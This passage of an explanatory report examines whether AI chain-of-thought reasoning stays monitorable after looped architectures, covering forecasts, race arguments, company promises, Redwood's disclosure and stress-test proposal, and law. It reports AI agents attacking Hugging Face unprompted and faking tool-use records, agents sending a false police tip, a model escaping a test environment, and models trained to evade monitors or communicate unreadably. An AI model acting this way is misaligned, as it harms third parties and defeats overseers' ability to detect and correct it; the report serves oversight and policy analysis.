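H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the chain of thought, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty after reading it. An empty chain of thought removes no uncertainty, so it gets no reward. The method uses neither a monitor nor labeled examples of misbehavior, so it avoids the problem in Google's experiment of directly rewarding text that looks innocent.

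Bakker and Anwar tested the extra training on three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable. One had undergone training that compressed its reasoning, one had learned to get past a monitor, and one had been trained on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models whose monitorability had not been reduced, the extra training made unsafe answers easier to predict, both from the text and by applying classifiers to the model's activations.

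The compressed model is the closest parallel to Astra, whose short chains of thought account for most of the gap with Sol. But the training can only strengthen a model's tendency to write down its reasoning, not make writing necessary again for a task the model can do in one pass. A text that predicts the output well may still leave out the reason for it.

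## Researchers' forecasts, and the promises and rules that could change them

Forecasters often call long stretches of latent reasoning "neuralese", but they define it differently. Some definitions would already cover Astra, while others require a model that can reason internally for an unlimited number of steps.

### AI 2027

The best-known forecast is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit run by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain gets "neuralese recurrence and memory" to work in March 2027. OpenBrain's model sends the numbers from its later layers back to its early ones, as COCONUT does, and stores its long-term memories as lists of numbers instead of written notes. To understand its reasoning, researchers have to ask it for a translation or rely on limited tools.

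The forecasters guessed that leading companies had avoided neuralese because sequential training leaves GPUs underused and the improvement in performance was too small to make up for it. They expected this tradeoff to look much better by April 2027 because techniques would improve and post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning, would take up a larger share of the work. They did not attribute the change to new chips. The earlier delay calculation supports the second reason, since exact recurrence slowed reinforcement learning far less than pretraining.

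The forecasters allowed that models might instead learn artificial languages that people can't read, or learn to pass messages in innocent-looking English. Models might also keep reasoning in mostly honest English, which would make misaligned goals much easier to notice. In July 2025 the forecasters postponed their median date for a superhuman AI programmer by a year and a half.

When news of Astra's looping broke, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project took it as a sign that events were moving faster than in the scenario. After Pachocki's statement about depth, Larsen called the change a minor increase in opaque serial depth. The forecast is still unresolved because OpenBrain's method is token-to-token recurrence, not looping.

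### Prediction markets

In June 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus asked when a company would first release a model with neuralese recurrence (*When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released*, 2025). That August, 13 forecasters gave a median date of June 19, 2027, with a quarter of the probability before September 18, 2026, and a quarter after September 11, 2028. By November, with 49 forecasters, the estimate had moved to December 1, 2027. If limited looping counted, Astra would have arrived earlier than most of them expected.

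Manifold, where people bet play money, hosted four similar questions with different tests. The loosest, *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space*, counts models that loop a block of layers. *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* counts only designs in which a state can pass through part of the network any number of times before it becomes a token. *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* depends mainly on whether people can still follow the model's thinking.

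The fourth question, Manifold's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, is about the first AI that speeds up AI progress 30-fold. To count as primarily using text, the AI must have no chain of more than 100,000 serial operations that bypasses the text.

| Test | Odds | Date of the odds | Does Astra meet the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reuses its weights on a hidden state before writing | 39% by January 2027, 57% by January 2028, 65% by January 2029 | April 2026 | apparently, if it counts as the leading model |
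| A state can loop an arbitrary number of times | 38% by January 2027, 54% by January 2028, 87% by January 2030 | December 2025 | not with a small fixed loop count |
| People can't follow the thinking of a leading model that millions use | 70% by the end of 2030 | February 2026 | no, although its text reveals less than Sol's |
| Text remains the main medium in the first AI that speeds up progress 30-fold | 47% | December 2025 | its text would probably qualify, but the question concerns a more capable system |

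These markets had about 7 to 22 traders each, so the odds are only a rough guide to expert opinion. None of the tests mentions hardware, and the odds don't show how much weight traders gave it.

The fourth question's limit of 100,000 serial operations is far more than a few loops could reach. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether, counts five serial operations per layer, which gives 470 for a forward pass of the 94-layer open-weight model Qwen3-235B. That model would have to loop its whole stack 213 times to exceed the limit. The post's preferred limit is 10,000, which would take 22 loops. Astra would perform about 1,000 operations per token if it executes 200 layers, the upper estimate from the comparison with GPT-4. But if Qwen3-235B sent its top-layer state back to the bottom at every token, it would exceed 10,000 operations after 22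 tokens and 100,000 after 213, roughly the length of a long paragraph.

### Forecasters who expected text to last

The Aether post, from the second half of 2025, gives six arguments for a move to neuralese and seven against. Its author reached no firm conclusion but thought text was somewhat more likely to last than the 47% on Manifold implied.

Two of the arguments against neuralese concern hardware. First, training can no longer be done in parallel. Second, companies rarely train a model for more than six months, so if each pass takes longer, the model trains on less text. Larger batches can make up for this only to a point. In neuralese's favor, the post argues that pretraining is becoming less dominant. Companies used to spend about 100 times as much computation on pretraining as on post-training, but the two appeared to be about equal for xAI's Grok 4.

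The post also gave reasons unrelated to chips for expecting text to last. Existing training data shows people reasoning in language, and a model has to produce language for its users anyway. Readable reasoning also helps developers find faults and customers write better prompts. However, the author doubted that companies would keep reasoning readable for safety's sake if neuralese models turned out to be much more capable.

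Astra weakens the post's argument that the failure of earlier attempts showed how hard it is to get recurrence working. It doesn't affect the post's argument about parallel training, which applies to carried states but not to loops.

*My AI Predictions for 2027* makes a more definite forecast that language models will still use text-based chains of thought in 2027. Astra fits this forecast so far. The paper also predicts that people will broadly acknowledge a plateau in language models, which is hard to reconcile with the large jump in ability that OpenAI's researchers describe.

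Korbak and colleagues warned in July 2025 that models with latent reasoning might not need to put any of their thoughts into words, but they didn't say when this might happen. They were concerned about training as well as architecture. For example, heavy reinforcement learning might make the written reasoning drift away from readable English, and rewards for tidy reasoning might make it less honest. Their warning was not based on hardware. The 41 authors included Pachocki and two of Astra's leading critics, Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research.

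### How one looped model could start a race

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* quotes Greenblatt as writing that Astra's reported design "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He worried mainly that developers would keep adding hidden computation until models reasoned almost entirely in internal numbers. Several experts similarly told Kahn they feared that OpenAI had made the technique normal and that rivals would copy and extend it. Hashim reports that some researchers regard any step that weakens monitoring for the sake of performance, however small, as "crossing the Rubicon".

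An incident in July 2026 made the stakes seem high. Several OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Greenblatt led Redwood's investigation and said it would have been much worse without the agents' chains of thought. The agents had also faked the records of some of their tool use. Greenblatt argued that agents capable of long latent reasoning could have built a much more elaborate false record without revealing the plan in their text.

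The argument for a race depends on the premise that hidden computation is worth using. The evidence for this is fairly good for looping, at least when memory is limited, as the gain from Koi-4B's second loop suggests.

Rivals also have to be able to copy the method, which is easy because researchers have published several looped designs that run on existing chips. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, expected other companies to find the technique soon and thought some might put efficiency ahead of monitorability.

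It is less clear that companies would keep adding depth. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood, warned that OpenAI could now increase recurrence massively. Mowshowitz argued that if greater depth works better, low depth is unlikely to last. But in the training experiments, loops after the second added little, so companies racing to add loops might stop at three or four. To go much further, they would have to share a cache between loops or carry a state between tokens. Experience with looping might make them more willing to try, but it wouldn't solve the problem of sequential training.

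Companies must also have too little reason of their own to protect monitoring. A developer benefits when readable reasoning reveals a fault, but much of the benefit goes to everyone else, so Mowshowitz expects developers to give up too much readability. By contrast, Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at OpenAI, expects poor monitorability to hold back responsible developers soon, because the same degree of misalignment does more harm in a more capable model.

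Finally, the race would have to be hard to reverse. Alex Mallen of Redwood expects that models that reason privately for long periods will develop concepts people don't understand, and that returning to language would then mean giving up a lot. Current models show little sign of this. Koi can still run with a single loop, though it scores much lower, and the model by Wang and colleagues lost little accuracy on school math without its carried state. A model that came to depend on its hidden state during long reinforcement learning might lose far more.

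So the argument that models with two to four loops will spread is fairly strong. It is weaker for a move from there to unlimited hidden reasoning, which would need a further breakthrough in training or a larger role for reinforcement learning.

### Replies from inside OpenAI

Pachocki said he wanted to keep confused reporting from setting off "a race into unmonitorability." OpenAI replies that it has kept Astra's depth low and that the growing ability of models is the larger threat to monitoring. Tomek Korbak, who was first author on the 2025 warning, now works at OpenAI and shares this view of Astra. He also wrote that the day a leading company trains a large recurrent model would be one of the darkest of the current AI era, and he wants companies to commit to preventing it.

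The first part is a good answer to people who thought Astra had stopped relying on text, but the second doesn't address the worry about a race. If models need less written reasoning simply because they are more capable, a limit on loops would protect less than its supporters hope, though more loops could still make the problem worse. Greater capability would also be the more worrying explanation, because a company can remove a loop more easily than it can give up better pretraining.

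Joshua Achiam, also at OpenAI, rejected the goal itself. He argued that the chain of thought was always too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard, and that safety plans built on keeping it readable would eventually fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it while it is useful and has no replacement. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the chain of thought the best current tool for safety. He was not too worried about a model twice as deep as GPT-4 but feared that developers would gradually move to large loop counts.

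Achiam may be right that the safeguard won't last, but it could still be worth keeping for a few years, depending on when something better arrives. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" predicted in September 2026 that monitors based on a model's internals would at least match chain-of-thought monitors within a year. Greenblatt thought this could happen mainly because chain-of-thought monitors would lose nearly all their value.

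Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, expects leading models to produce 10,000 tokens per second within a few years and doubts that anyone could monitor them at that speed. But another model does the monitoring, and it can run on the same fast chips. The text would remain readable, though the speed would make it harder for people to step in before an agent acts.

### What companies have promised

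OpenAI makes the most direct promise in its system card for Astra, where it says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behavior carries over to new situations. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI didn't explain how it would define the limit. Without a number or a named test, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has reached the limit. The exception would also let the company go past it if it judged other evidence good enough.

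The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In an issue brief of January 27, 2026, before Astra, it recommended that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning until interpretability methods offer similar insight. It suggested that a developer might turn down a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. It also asked developers to publish monitorability results where appropriate.

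All else is rarely equal, and the Forum wrote that other considerations might override its recommendations, so a member could add loops to cut costs and still claim to have followed the brief. The brief's main effect is that members have agreed to weigh loss of monitorability as a drawback.

In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues recommended that a developer deploying a new architecture without a monitorable chain of thought should explain the decision in the model's system card, which would be easier to verify. They also suggested that the developer might go back to an earlier version of the model if monitorability falls during training. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the paper, but only as individuals, so it doesn't commit their employers.

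### Redwood's disclosure proposal

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what companies could disclose without publishing their designs. Each company would report the rough range of opaque serial depth across its models, preferably as a multiple of a public model's depth. An outside evaluator would verify the report without needing to see the architecture, since it could be enough to interview employees and give staff a way to report false statements.

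The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that the company uses only internally. Including prototypes matters because a company can abandon a hard-to-monitor design much more easily at that stage than after release.

Redwood Research also wants companies to test regularly, for example every six months, how well monitoring works when a model tries to evade it. In these tests, a model tries to complete a harmful side task while a monitor reads its reasoning. Testers begin with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. The training guards against a model that does badly on the tests on purpose. Outside experts would see the full results and run their own tests.

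Finally, each company would publish its policy on trading performance against monitorability and the rough share of its research that goes into designs with more latent reasoning. Redwood accepts that this would reveal some intellectual property. Achiam worried about that kind of disclosure because news of a successful technique helps rivals adopt it. Reporting only a multiple would limit the problem, but rivals could still infer from a sudden jump in depth that a company had found more depth worthwhile.

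Depth figures also miss some risks. If agents share parts of their KV caches, they could communicate in a form people can't read while adding little serial depth. Redwood therefore also asks companies to describe how their agents communicate.

### Legal duties

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a binding rule. Signing is voluntary, but signatories must send the EU's AI Office a safety and security report on their models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, argues that the code turns the reporting researchers requested in 2025 into a regulatory filing. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) suggests a weaker duty, listing transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as one of several measures a company can use to reduce serious risks, alongside filtering training data and releasing a model in stages. A signatory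 could therefore choose other measures, as long as it kept the risks acceptable.

In the United States, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argued in *Suspicious Minds*, published on the legal site Lawfare on November 18, that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. Besides the Hugging Face attack, they cite Anthropic agents that ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and a Gemini model that broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies. They hold that gains in capability must not reduce people's ability to examine AI systems. The article is addressed to lawmakers and courts and does not itself impose any duty on developers.

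Pachocki has called for widely mandated safety bars that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, wants legislation that would let independent experts examine companies' architectures and report to the government and the public. The main weakness of the current promises is that outsiders have to take a company's word for its model's depth, and such audits would address that.

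| Measure | Whom it binds | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limit | OpenAI, by its own promise | very little without a stated threshold |
| The Forum's brief | nobody | whether members publish monitorability results |
| Redwood's proposal | companies that adopt it | depth relative to public models, and results of stress tests |
| EU code of practice | companies that sign it | the AI Office receives the reports |
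| The argument in Lawfare | nobody | nothing unless lawmakers or courts act on it |

### What a limit on depth would cost

Koi-4B gives a rough idea of what developers would lose. With four loops, it executes 2.38 times as many layers as with one, so each extra loop adds 46% of the one-loop depth.

| Maximum loops | Depth relative to one loop | Index score | Points lost compared with four loops |
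|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 18 | 11 |
| 2 | 1.46× | 26 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.92× | 28 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.38× | 29 | 0 |

A rule that allowed twice the original depth would permit three loops, and Koi would lose one point. It would lose 11 points if looping were banned, so a developer of small models would have a strong reason to resist a ban.

A large company could respond to such a ban by adding separate layers. It could replace two loops through 1 TB of weights with a single pass through 2 TB, and the extra memory would cost about $24,000 to $44,000 per running copy at the HBM4 prices forecast for 2027. The new layers would probably work better than the second loop, but they would add just as much hidden depth. A ban on loops alone would therefore raise costs without keeping more of the reasoning in text. A limit on total depth would apply equally to both designs and also cover caches that loops share.

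Companies would give up almost nothing today by accepting a limit set at a much higher loop count. No experiment has shown a benefit from running a large model's whole stack 22 times, and each token would take about 22 times as long. Companies would also give up little for now by promising not to carry a hidden state between tokens, since the gains measured so far are small. They would give up more if reinforcement learning taught models to make good use of long hidden chains, so they have more reason to agree before that happens.
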